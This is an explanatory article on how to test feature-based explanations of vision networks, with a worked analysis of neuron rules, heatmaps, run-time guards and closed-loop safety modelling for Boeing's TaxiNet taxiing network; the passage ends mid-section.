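# Testing Feature-Based Explanations of Vision Networks

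## What feature-based explanations claim and how a test can support them

Feature-based explanations describe how a vision network works using concepts that people can name. A vision network is a program that takes an image and outputs something about it, such as the kind of vehicle it shows or the position of an aircraft on a taxiway. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines how the network gets from image to output. It adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the network until the outputs fit a collection of example images. An engineer who reads those numbers learns little about why the output is correct for one image and wrong for another. A feature-based explanation links some of the network's internal numbers to a concept, meaning a property of the image such as a shadow, a pedestrian or the painted line down the centre of a taxiway. The name comes from research on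 one kind of explanation, the neuron rule, which calls such a property a "feature".

### What a vision network computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel if it is in colour. The network processes them in a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function g to the sum:

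a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that image. The weights and the constant stay the same after training, but the activation changes from image to image. The explanations discussed here all start from activations.

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations called a channel. Papers often treat a channel as one neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any single number that can be computed from the input, including a weighted sum of many neurons.

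A vision network's output depends on its task. A classifier computes a score for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. A regression network outputs quantities, such as the distance in metres from an aircraft's nose to the centre line and the aircraft's heading angle. An object detector outputs a list of boxes drawn around parts of the image, each with a class and a confidence score. These differences matter for testing because a change in output means something different for each task. Deleting a neuron may lower a classifier's score for "truck" while "truck" remains the prediction. In a regression network, any shift in the output changes the prediction by an amount measured in units such as metres or degrees. An object detector makes many predictions per image, so an explanation has to specify which box it is about.

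### Four forms of explanation

The simplest feature-based explanation labels a single neuron with a concept. For example, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classifies places, in which unit 13 responds to table lamps.

A neuron rule marks a concept as present or absent in an image whenever the activations of several neurons all lie in given ranges. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rule that marks a concept as present whenever neuron 15 of the second layer outputs at most 0.68 and neuron 9 of that layer outputs at most 0.34.

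A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space, learned from example images with and without the concept. In a network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, for example, the direction might represent a hospital's tag in the image. An image's position along that direction would indicate how strongly the layer represents the tag.

An engineer can also measure the concept with a second model trained on images and their captions. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, to check whether "metallic" is more strongly present than "ears" whenever a classifier's output is "truck".

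### Information, use and practical help

A person who says that some neurons stand for the centre line may be making one or more of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The information claim is that the neurons' activations carry information about the centre line. The use claim is that the network uses this information to compute its output. The engineering claim is that knowing about the link between the neurons and the centre line helps an engineer prevent failures.

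To support the information claim, a test need only show that the activations help predict whether the concept is present, on labelled images not used to build the explanation. Even an untrained network can meet this standard. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which they could vary shape, texture and colour independently, and trained a simple linear decoder to recover each property from a network's activations. The decoder recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a standard image classifier. On a second set of images, large letters made of small ones, it recovered both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. The untrained network had not learned any task for which it could use these properties. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify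 one property while the others varied at random. In most cases the irrelevant properties became harder to recover, but decoding stayed above chance. These were synthetic images and fairly old architectures, so the percentages may not carry over to a taxiing network, but the gap between what can be decoded and what the network uses does not depend on the exact figures.

A layer can contain information about a feature that the network's output does not depend on. Suppose the last layer before the output has two neurons. Neuron A varies with the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and neuron B outputs 1 when the image shows a shadow and 0 when it does not. If the output is 2A + 0B, then B will pass any test of the information claim, but setting it to zero does not change the output. Likewise, if the output is the weighted sum w·a of a layer's activations a, and a concept vector v satisfies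 w·v = 0, then moving the activations any distance t along v does not change the output, because w·(a + tv) = w·a. One can check this in the last layer by reading the weights, but in earlier layers, with several non-linear layers before the output, one has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

Such a deliberate change is an intervention, and it provides the evidence needed to support the use claim. The experimenter can intervene on the image, for example by painting out only the centre line. If the output changes, the network depends on something the edit altered, though not necessarily through the neurons named in the explanation. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by removing regions of an image and accepting a region as the visual basis of an internal feature only if removing it switches the feature off.

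The other option is to intervene on the neurons. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and set the output of chosen units to zero. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one impaired the network's recognition of ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This is strong evidence that the network uses these units specifically to recognise ski resorts. It is less certain that the network uses them *as* detectors of snow and trees, because a unit labelled "snow" may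 respond to other things as well, and setting it to zero removes those responses too. The labels alone would have been even weaker evidence. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that matching units to concepts does not show whether the units play the concepts' functional role.

A removal experiment also needs a control, since deleting any part of a network might hurt its performance. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, Elazar and colleagues erased a linguistic property from the model's activations and measured the effect on its behaviour. As a control, they compared this with the effect of erasing the same number of randomly chosen directions. They concluded that how easily a property can be read out of a model is not correlated with how important the property is for the task, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient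 for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places this problem in computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates association (what occurs together), intervention (what happens when something is changed), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. Decoding accuracy is evidence about association, and the ski-resort experiment is evidence about intervention. An accident investigator who asks whether the network would have judged *this* image correctly without the shadow is asking a counterfactual question, which average effects over many images do not settle.

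### Why practical help needs its own test

Even when interventions have established that a network uses a concept, this finding may not help an engineer. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by the decisions they make possible, and they count only actions that people would not have taken otherwise. Meeting this standard requires measuring an outcome, such as faults found or errors avoided, and comparing it with what simpler methods achieve.

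Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers planted misleading signals, such as a tag or a striped pattern, in training images so that some of the resulting networks relied on a signal unrelated to the task. Participants saw either a dog-breed classifier's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation, including one based on concept vectors, and rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend the classifier for deployment. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals but not the other. In the unwarned group, none of the explanations was effective in exposing the defective networks. In the warned group, there was evidence of effectiveness only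 for concept vectors, and only when the signal was visible. This makes sense, since somebody must think of a concept before anyone can collect examples of it, but it is a serious limitation because engineers most need help with the faults nobody has thought of.

The engineering claim does not strictly depend on the use claim. If a rule reliably recognises images without a centre line, a monitor could hand control to the pilot whenever the rule applies. This could prevent accidents even if the network did not use the neurons in the rule. Justifying the monitor would require the information claim and a measurement showing that handing over control in those cases reduces errors.

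### Precision, recall and base rate

For neuron rules, the usual measures of the information claim are precision and recall. Rule precision is the share of the images satisfying a rule for which its conclusion is true. Rule recall is the share of the images for which the conclusion is true that satisfy the rule. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, describe the two as the rule's correctness and its applicability. With TP for the images that satisfy the rule and bear out its conclusion, FP for those that satisfy it and contradict the conclusion, and FN for those that the rule should have covered and did not:

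precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

In a hypothetical set of 100 runway images, 80 show a centre line. The base rate of the concept, the share of all test images that show it, is 80%. One rule concludes that the centre line is present, and another that it is absent. The last row of the table gives the result of answering "present" every time without using the network.

| Conclusion | Images satisfying the rule | Conclusion true (TP) | Conclusion false (FP) | Missed (FN) | Precision | Recall |
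|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 50 | 48 | 2 | 32 | 96% | 60% |
| Centre line absent | 10 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 70% | 35% |
| Always "present" | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% |

A rule's precision means little without the base rate. Always answering "present" would be right for 80% of the images, so the "present" rule's 96% is a gain of 16 points. The "absent" rule's 70% is a gain of 50 points, because always answering "absent" would be right for only 20%. The number of images matters too. The 70% comes from seven correct answers out of ten, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true precision between about 35% and 93%. The explanation also doesn't cover 40 of the 100 images, because they satisfy neither rule.

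Precision and recall can mean different things in different papers. Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation as a prediction of when a neuron will be active, which reverses the roles of the two terms. They use "recall" for the share of a neuron's strongly activating images that show the concept, which corresponds to precision as defined above. Their "precision" corresponds to rule recall.

### Why the test needs held-out images

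These figures mean little if they come from the images that produced the explanation. A network has so many neurons that some will fit almost any set of labels by accident. Suppose an engineer has ten images, five with a shadow and five without, and 1,000 neurons whose activations are independent random noise. A neuron separates the two groups perfectly if its five highest activations all fall on the images with a shadow, or all on those without. There are 252 ways to choose five images out of ten, and two of them give a perfect separation, so the chance is 2/252, or about 0.8%. The engineer can therefore expect about eight of the 1,000 neurons to separate the groups perfectly, though none would detect shadows in new images better than chance. Real activations are neither random nor independent, but a rule may combine several neurons with a freely chosen threshold for each, which makes accidental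 fits even easier.

Feature-Guided Analysis learns neuron rules with decision trees and keeps only those with no exceptions among the original images, so their precision on those images is 100% by construction. Formica and colleagues reproduce earlier results for a taxiing network in which the precision of two such rules dropped to 13.5% and 0% on new images.

A fair test computes precision and recall only on held-out images, which are labelled images that played no part in building the explanation. Interventions need the same separation. In the ski-resort experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images, then used other images to measure the effect of removing them. Held-out images lose their value if an engineer tries fifty rules on them and reports the best, because the choice then depends partly on chance features of those images. A random split of one collection also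 leaves both halves with the same gaps. If every image with a centre line was taken in bright sun, a rule that responds to brightness will pass as a centre-line rule in both halves, and its failure will appear only on images taken in cloudy weather.

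## Neuron rules for aircraft taxiing

A pilot taxiing an aircraft follows the painted line down the middle of the taxiway or runway. TaxiNet, a research network from Boeing, uses a camera image of the runway to estimate how far the aircraft is from that line. Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tested Feature-Guided Analysis (FGA), the method of learning neuron rules with decision trees, on TaxiNet. Formica and colleagues later used the same main title for their replication. The 2023 team included contractors at NASA's Ames Research Center and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, so it could work on a proprietary network that outsiders could not obtain.

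### The network and its task

TaxiNet has two outputs. The cross-track error is the sideways distance in metres between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. In normal use a controller steers the aircraft by these two numbers. Experts on the application supplied a definition of a correct output. With y₀ for the cross-track error, y₁ for the heading error and an asterisk for the true value, the network is correct on an image if

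|y₀ − y₀*| ≤ 1.0 m and |y₁ − y₁*| ≤ 5°

On the test set, the network's average absolute error was 0.366 m for the first output and 1.645° for the second. Both averages are well within the limits, but they do not measure how often individual errors exceed those limits. An average error of 0.366 m could occur with no violations or with violations on more than a third of the images.

The network has 24 layers. Three dense layers near the end, before the output layer, have 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Each neuron in a dense layer takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules only in the 160 neurons in these three layers, reasoning that early layers extract features from the image and the dense layers combine them into a decision.

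An overlapping team had already mined rules from a Boeing centre-line network with the same layer sizes. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues treated each neuron as "on" if its activation was above zero and "off" otherwise, and looked for combinations of these states that went with correct or incorrect outputs. One rule was that if five particular neurons in the first dense layer were all off, the cross-track error would be within 1.0 m of the truth. It held for 1,792 of the images used to find it. Such a rule may help predict a failure, but it doesn't refer to anything on the runway. FGA keeps the neurons on the left-hand side of the rule and puts a concept on the right. It also learns a threshold for each neuron instead of fixing it at zero.

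### How FGA learns a rule

The procedure starts with a small set of images that a person has labelled 1 if they show the concept and 0 if they do not. The engineer runs each image through the trained network, which stays unchanged, and records the activations of one layer. Each image then has a label and a list of activations, which is ten numbers long for the third dense layer of TaxiNet.

A decision tree then learns to predict the label from the activations. It begins with all the images in one group and splits them in two according to whether one neuron's activation is above a threshold. The learning procedure tries many neurons and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the labels within each group least mixed. It then splits each group in the same way. A group it does not split further is called a leaf.

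Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 runway images include 16 with a shadow, and that the layer has only two neurons, A and B. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of images with the concept. At the start p is 0.4 and the impurity is 0.48. Splitting at A = 0.7 puts 15 shadow images and 5 others on the low side, with an impurity of 0.375, and 1 shadow image and 19 others on the high side, with an impurity of 0.095. The average is 0.235, about half of what it was. A second round of splits, this time on B, gives four leaves:

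| Activations in the leaf | With shadow | Without shadow | What FGA does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≤ 0.7 and B ≤ 0.5 | 12 | 0 | Keeps it as a rule for "shadow present" |
| A ≤ 0.7 and B > 0.5 | 3 | 5 | Discards it |
| A > 0.7 and B ≤ 0.2 | 1 | 3 | Discards it |
| A > 0.7 and B > 0.2 | 0 | 16 | Keeps it as a rule for "shadow absent" |

FGA keeps only pure leaves, those in which all the images have the same label. Each path from the top of the tree to a pure leaf is a rule. In the example, an image with A = 0.65 and B = 0.45 satisfies the rule for "shadow present", but an image with almost the same activations, A = 0.71 and B = 0.45, satisfies the rule for "shadow absent".

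Geometrically, each rule is a box. With two neurons one can draw the activations on a sheet of paper, and each leaf covers a rectangle. With 100 neurons the box has 100 dimensions, most of them unrestricted, because a path through the tree mentions only a few neurons. In general a rule has the form

(l₁ ≤ a₁ ≤ u₁) and (l₂ ≤ a₂ ≤ u₂) and … ⇒ concept present (or absent)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are activations and the l's and u's are the lower and upper limits that the tree has set.

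Using only pure leaves reduces coverage. In the example, 12 of the 40 images fall in discarded leaves, so no FGA rule applies to them, and the "present" rule covers only 12 of the 16 shadow images. The requirement can be stricter than an engineer would want. Formica and colleagues illustrate the method with a tree in which one leaf holds 66 images with the concept and 3 without. A rule from that leaf would be right for 96% of the images it was built on, but FGA discards it.

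A tree usually has several pure leaves for the same concept. A leaf's support is the number of extraction images in it, and the one of these leaves with the most support gives the rule with the highest recall on the extraction images.

### Choosing the concepts and labelling the images

FGA relies on people to propose concepts and label images for them. Gopinath and colleagues describe this as a difficult process that took several rounds of discussion with experts. Concepts can come from the settings of the flight simulator that produced the images or from written requirements for the system. The team settled on ten concepts: centre line, shadow, skid marks, position, heading, time of day, weather, visibility, runway intersections, and objects such as runway lights or birds.

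Such a list reflects what the experts already suspect. In the earlier study, Kadron and colleagues examined a group of images on which the network misjudged the cross-track error, and the pixels that mattered most for the rule's neurons suggested that a blue line in the image was interfering. None of the ten concepts refers to a blue line. If such a line caused errors in TaxiNet, the rules could reveal it only indirectly, through a listed concept that happened to correlate with it.

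The team then hand-labelled 450 images from the network's test set for every concept, using half to extract rules and the other half to validate them. The labels showed large gaps in the collection before the team extracted any rules. All the images were taken in daytime, under cloudy skies and in high visibility, and the only objects on the runway were lights. The experts learned from this which images they needed to add for training and testing.

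### Results on the validation images

The results cover five of the ten concepts: centre line, shadow, skid marks, position and heading. The team mined a separate rule for each value of interest, such as "left", "right" and "on" for the aircraft's position relative to the line. Formica and colleagues reprint the original study's figures for all twelve rules. The table omits precision on the extraction images because it is 100% for every rule.

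| Rule's conclusion | Conditions in the rule | Recall, extraction images | Precision, validation images | Recall, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 4 | 92.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Centre line absent | 2 | 40.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| Shadow present | 3 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| Shadow absent | 3 | 94.5% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Dark skid marks | 2 | 52.5% | 94.4% | 43.5% |
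| Light skid marks | 4 | 97.8% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| No skid marks | 2 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position left | 3 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Position right | 3 | 90.0% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Position on | 6 | 45.0% | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Heading away | 3 | 65.0% | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Heading towards | 7 | 83.0% | 73.9% | 16.5% |
| Average | 3.5 | 74.7% | 76.7% | 61.9% |

Eight of the twelve rules have a precision above 90% with no more than four conditions each, which is encouraging for a method that needs only a few hundred labelled images. Few rules have a precision near the average of 76.7%, since most do much better and two do very badly. Combining precision and recall into a single score would also hide the difference between a rule such as "centre line absent", which is never wrong here but seldom applies, and "heading away", which applies to nearly all the images it should but also to many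 it shouldn't.

### The counts behind the percentages

Some of the image counts can be inferred from the reported percentages. "Position on" has a precision of 13.5% and a recall of 45.5%. The smallest whole numbers that fit are 5 of 37 and 5 of 11, which would mean that 37 images satisfied the rule, 5 of those showed the aircraft on the line, and 11 images in all showed it there. The other position rules support this reading. If 85 of 113 "left" images and 96 of 101 "right" images satisfied their rules, the recall figures match the printed ones to within a rounding step, and the three groups total 225 images, half of 450.

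The recall of 45.5% is based on only 11 images, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 17% to 77%. The interval for precision is narrower, from 5% to 29%, and even the top of that range is poor. The rule is still probably better than chance. Only 4.9% of the 225 images showed the aircraft on the line, so 37 images picked at random would have included about two of them, and the rule picked out five. "On" is harder to capture than "left" or "right" because it is a narrow band between the two. A rule may need both a lower and an upper limit to isolate it, and the extraction half probably had few examples from which to learn them.

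The same arithmetic gives counts for the centre line and the shadow, on the assumption that all 225 validation images had a label for each:

| Rule's conclusion | Images satisfying the rule | Conclusion true | Images it should cover | Base rate | Precision minus base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 215 | 200 | 200 | 88.9% | 4 points |
| Centre line absent | 3 | 3 | 25 | 11.1% | 89 points |
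| Shadow present | 45 | 45 | 65 | 28.9% | 71 points |
| Shadow absent | 165 | 160 | 160 | 71.1% | 26 points |
| Position left | 85 | 85 | 113 | 50.2% | 50 points |
| Position right | 104 | 96 | 101 | 44.9% | 47 points |
| Position on | 37 | 5 | 11 | 4.9% | 9 points |

These counts change the ranking of the rules. "Centre line present", with a precision of 93% and a recall of 100%, looks like one of the best in the study. But the base rate is 89%, so its precision is a gain of only 4 points. The rule also applied to 15 of the 25 images that had no centre line, which are the ones an engineer would most want to separate out. (One other set of counts fits the rounding, with 133 images that show the line and 92 that do not. In that case 64% of the validation images would satisfy the rule. The figure for the whole test set, 91%, is much closer to the 96% that the counts in the table imply.)

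The 100% precision for "centre line absent" probably comes from only three images, so the true precision could be as low as 29% at the 95% confidence level. The shadow rules have more support. All 45 images that satisfied the "shadow present" rule had a shadow, although fewer than a third of the validation images did. This is good evidence that the dense layers carry information about shadows, at least for images like these.

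The high figures for "left" and "right" are less surprising. Boeing trained the network to output the distance from the centre line, so its last layers have to encode which side the aircraft is on. One could presumably read the side directly from the first output, and comparing the neuron rules with that simple method would show whether they add anything for this concept. Shadows and skid marks are more informative test cases because the network's outputs do not include them.

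The rule for "no skid marks" had a precision and a recall of 0% on the validation images. Formica and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data, and report that only five extraction images satisfied the rule. However, the rule's recall on the extraction images was 60%, and five is not 60% of any whole number. This suggests that there were instead five images without skid marks, three of which satisfied the rule. Either way, the tree had very few images without skid marks to learn from. The 0% precision may mean that the rule applied only to the wrong images, or that it applied to no validation images, in which case the precision would be undefined (0/0) and reported as zero by convention.

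### Heatmaps of the neurons in a rule

A rule for "centre line present" could score well by responding to something that usually accompanies the line. To check for this, Gopinath and colleagues made heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the rule's neurons.

They used GradCAM++, a technique developed for image classifiers. It starts from the last convolutional layer, where each number in a channel still corresponds to a region of the image. For each channel, it computes a weight that measures how strongly a small increase in the channel's values would raise the quantity of interest. It then takes the weighted sum of the channels, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the resulting grid over the image. In a classifier the quantity of interest is the score of a class, but here the team used the activations of the neurons in the rule.

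Kadron and colleagues had found a practical reason for this change. GradCAM++ highlighted most of the image when they applied it directly to the cross-track output, but applying it to the neurons in a rule for correct outputs highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, where the relevant distance can be measured.

In the TaxiNet study, the heatmap for "centre line present" highlighted the centre line, and the heatmaps for shadows and skid marks highlighted the shadow of the aircraft's nose and the skid marks. For an image without a centre line, the heatmap did not clearly show what the network was using, and the network's output was wrong.

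The maps make some alternative explanations less likely. If the "centre line present" rule had depended on the brightness of the sky, the map should have highlighted the sky. But the maps cannot establish that the neurons respond to centre lines specifically, because neurons that react to any long bright stripe would produce the same maps on these images. Distinguishing the two would require images with other stripes. The published maps also cover only a few images, and a map can depend heavily on which images go into it. When Kadron and colleagues averaged the maps of 236 images that satisfied the same rule, only a very small part of the image remained highlighted, so they averaged over short runs of consecutive frames instead.

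The maps also do not show that the network uses the concept. They trace the influence of the image as far as the neurons in the rule, but not on to the two outputs. Gopinath and colleagues did not paint out a shadow or set a neuron to zero to see whether the estimated position changed. Their evidence therefore supports the information claim for several concepts but does not settle the use claim.

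### Labelling 2,000 images with the rules

The rules were meant partly to save labelling work. The team applied its two centre-line rules to all 2,000 test images. The "present" rule applied to 1,822 images and the "absent" rule to 79, which leaves 99 undecided, or more if any image satisfied both rules, as can happen when the rules come from different layers. People had already labelled 450 of the 2,000 images, so the rules supplied new labels for at most 1,550.

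The team estimated the accuracy of these labels by looking at some of the images, but gave no count of the errors and did not say how it chose the images. This check can reveal gross failures, but it can't distinguish a precision of 93% from one of 85%.

A rough calculation shows that the validation figures do not carry over unchanged. If the "present" rule has a precision of 93%, about 128 of its 1,822 images have no centre line. With the 79 "absent" images and all 99 undecided ones included, at most 306 images have no line. If all the "absent" labels are correct, that rule has a recall of at least 26%, more than twice the 12% measured on the validation half. The likely reason is again the small number of validation images, since the 12% comes from three images out of 25, which is compatible with a true recall of up to about 31%.

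### Error rates by concept

Gopinath and colleagues then used the labels from the rules to study where TaxiNet goes wrong. For each concept, they compared images that satisfied the "present" rule with images that satisfied the "absent" rule, measuring the network's average error and the share of images on which it broke the correctness limits. The network did poorly on images labelled as having a shadow or dark skid marks, and broke the limits on a high share of them. It also had difficulty when the centre line was missing.

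The last result is unsurprising, since an image without a centre line may not contain the information the task requires. The paper proposes treating the line as part of the network's operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system is supposed to work. The centre-line rules could then be used to reject unsuitable images during taxiing, much as *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) did with rules for incorrect outputs mined from the same three dense layers.

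The results for shadows and skid marks are more useful to an engineer because they suggest a remedy. Engineers could use the rules to find more images with shadows and dark skid marks, then retrain the network on them. Whether this would work is uncertain, since the team did not report retraining the network and the shadow itself might not be the cause of the errors.

One problem is confounding. The shadow of the aircraft's nose depends on the sun's direction relative to the aircraft, so images with a shadow may also share a heading or a stretch of runway, and either could make them difficult. Comparing images with and without a shadow at the same position and heading would help, but removing the shadow from an image and leaving the rest unchanged would be better.

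The other comes from how the team formed the groups. The "shadow present" group consists of images whose activations lie in a certain box, not of all images with a shadow. By the counts above, the rule missed 20 of the 65 shadow images in the validation half. The network also computes its position estimate from the layers that contain the rule's neurons, so the box may pick out the shadow images on which the network does unusually badly or unusually well. One could check this directly by comparing error rates on the 450 hand-labelled images, which doesn't require any rule.

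The study also gives two example rules that combine several concepts to explain the network's behaviour. Under the first, the output is correct if the centre line is present, there is no shadow and the aircraft's position is "on". Under the second, it is incorrect if there is no centre line, the heading is "away" and the position is "right". Such rules are close to what an engineer would want in a failure report. But the paper omits the procedure for generating them, and the first rule depends on "position on". A monitor that had to detect that condition from the neurons would be wrong for 32 of every 37 images that satisfied the neuron rule.

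### What the images could not test

All 450 images, including the validation half, had the same time of day, weather and visibility. A tree cannot learn to separate day from night when every image shows day, and a rule that always predicted "day" would score 100% on precision and recall. Five of the experts' ten concepts have no rule in the results, and this lack of variation explains at least these three.

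The gaps also limit the rules that do exist. Every centre line in the study appeared in daylight, under cloud and in clear air. At night the line may be visible only in the aircraft's lights, and in fog its far end disappears. Either condition could move the activations out of the box that defines "centre line present", or move the activations of an image without a line into it. The shadow rules have the same problem because shadows tend to be faint under cloud but have hard edges in direct sun. The validation figures do not cover night, fog or direct sun.

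Even for cloudy daytime conditions, 225 validation images are a small sample. The values in the results allow 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations of centre line, shadow, skid marks, position and heading, or about three images per combination if the images were evenly spread. They were not, since only about 11 showed the aircraft on the line. A rule could therefore fail whenever, say, a shadow falls across dark skid marks, and the validation images might not include an example of the failure.

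The images may also not be fully independent. Images for networks of this kind typically come from X-Plane, a flight simulator that produces frames at regular intervals as the aircraft moves, so neighbouring frames look almost alike. Kadron and colleagues found a sequence of 795 consecutive images that all satisfied the same neuron rule. If neighbouring frames fell into different halves of the 450, some validation images were nearly identical to extraction images, and the rules would score better on them than on images of a new runway. A stricter split would assign each taxiing run entirely to one half, or hold back an entire airport for validation.

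## Taxiing explanations tested in closed loop and by proof

The neuron rules for the centre line and other concepts were scored on a few hundred separate images. When an aircraft taxis, a wrong position estimate leads to a wrong turn, which changes the next image. The error may then grow, or the controller may correct it, and scores on separate images cannot show which. They also cannot rule out that an explanation fails on an image slightly different from those in the sample. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) addresses the feedback problem by calculating how often the whole taxiing system would end up in an unsafe state. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces sampling with mathematical proof, but for a much smaller network than Boeing's, though both are called TaxiNet.

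### How perception errors enter the model

It is very hard to write equations for how a camera turns every position, light and weather condition into an image. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore took the camera and the network out of their model and put a table of error frequencies in their place. They divided the sideways position, from −8 m to 8 m, into five bins of 3.2 m, and the heading, from −35° to 35°, into three bins. They then ran Boeing's network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often each true bin led to each estimated bin. For the heading, the counts were:

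| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as negative | Estimated as positive | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (about −12° to 12°) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| Negative (below −12°) | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0.0%) | 2,101 |
| Positive (above 12°) | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

Each percentage serves as a probability in the model. If C(s, e) is the number of images with true bin s and estimated bin e, the probability of estimating e when the truth is s is

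α(s, e) = C(s, e) / (C(s, 0) + C(s, 1) + C(s, 2))

The network picks the right heading bin for 70% of the images, but when it misjudges a straight heading, it errs on the negative side about 14 times as often as on the positive side. An average error does not show this imbalance, which matters for a controller because errors in one direction do not cancel out over time.

At each step, the model then draws an estimated position and heading, with probabilities that depend on the aircraft's true state. The controller uses these estimates to choose a steering action, and a simple model of the aircraft's movement gives the next true state. This is a discrete-time Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the chain ever reaches an error state. The team examined two errors that Boeing had specified.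 In the first, the aircraft moves more than 8 m from the centre line and so leaves the taxiway. In the second, it turns by more than 35°, after which it would be difficult to manoeuvre.

The calculation is exact for the model, so its usefulness depends on how well the model matches taxiing. One assumption is that the 11,108 images are independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions stay the same. The network's average errors on these images were 1.185 m and 7.86°, respectively more than three and four times the averages in the study of concept rules, although the architecture was the same. The error table could shift this much between tests, whether because the images differed or because the trained weights did.

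The model also assumes that errors are independent from step to step, which is doubtful. Suppose the aircraft's heading stays in the positive bin for three steps. Under the model, the chance that the network misjudges it all three times is 0.484³, or about 11%. If the three images look almost the same, the chance could be close to 48%. Errors do seem to come in runs. Kadron and colleagues found that the 403 images satisfying one rule for incorrect cross-track estimates included 24 runs of consecutive frames, the longest with 34 frames. The model may therefore understate the probability of leaving the taxiway.

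Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the safety probabilities, using the counts behind each percentage. A count of zero in the table makes an error impossible in the model, although with 0 cases out of 2,101 the true rate could still be about 0.14%. The intervals account for this uncertainty, but they cannot correct for unrepresentative images. If the network is less accurate in the dark and the collection contains few dark images, the intervals will be wrong even though they are narrow.

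### Prophecy's rules as run-time guards

A run-time guard checks each image during taxiing and rejects it if the network's output is likely to be wrong. The team built its guard with Prophecy, which Kadron and colleagues had used to mine their on/off rules. Prophecy's public code, *Property Inference from Deep Neural Networks*, builds on a 2019 paper by Gopinath, Converse, Păsăreanu and Taly. Like Feature-Guided Analysis, Prophecy learns decision trees from activations, but its rules predict whether the output is correct rather than what the image shows.

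One rule that Kadron and colleagues mined for incorrect outputs requires neurons 53 and 20 of the first dense layer to be on and five others to be off. Their example of a rule for correct outputs requires neuron 53 to be off. From 13,885 images they obtained 396 rules for correct behaviour and 418 for incorrect behaviour, each satisfied by at least ten images. On 2,777 test images, the best rules for incorrect behaviour had a precision above 70%. A guard with that precision would sometimes reject an image for which the network's output is correct, which does little harm if the next image arrives in time.

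The appendix of *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* lists one rule for incorrect behaviour that covered 755 of 5,554 images. The full guard rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images, or 17.9%. If that rule applied at the same rate across all 11,108 images, it would account for about 1,510 of the rejections. Since 5,554 is exactly half of 11,108, the team may have mined the rules from half of the images. In that case, the guard's error table includes images used to build the guard, and its effect on new images would probably be smaller.

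When the guard rejects an image, the modelled system takes another camera reading. After a fixed number of consecutive rejections, it aborts or switches to a fail-safe state. The team calculated a new error table from the 9,125 images that passed the guard and used it whenever an image passed.

### The effect on safety

The study compared a model without a guard to one guarded only by Prophecy's rules for incorrect behaviour. The guard used no concept rules. The paper mentions other possible checks, such as testing whether small changes to an image alter the output, but the team could not use them off the shelf because TaxiNet is a regression network, contains a type of neuron that many tools do not support, and came without its training data.

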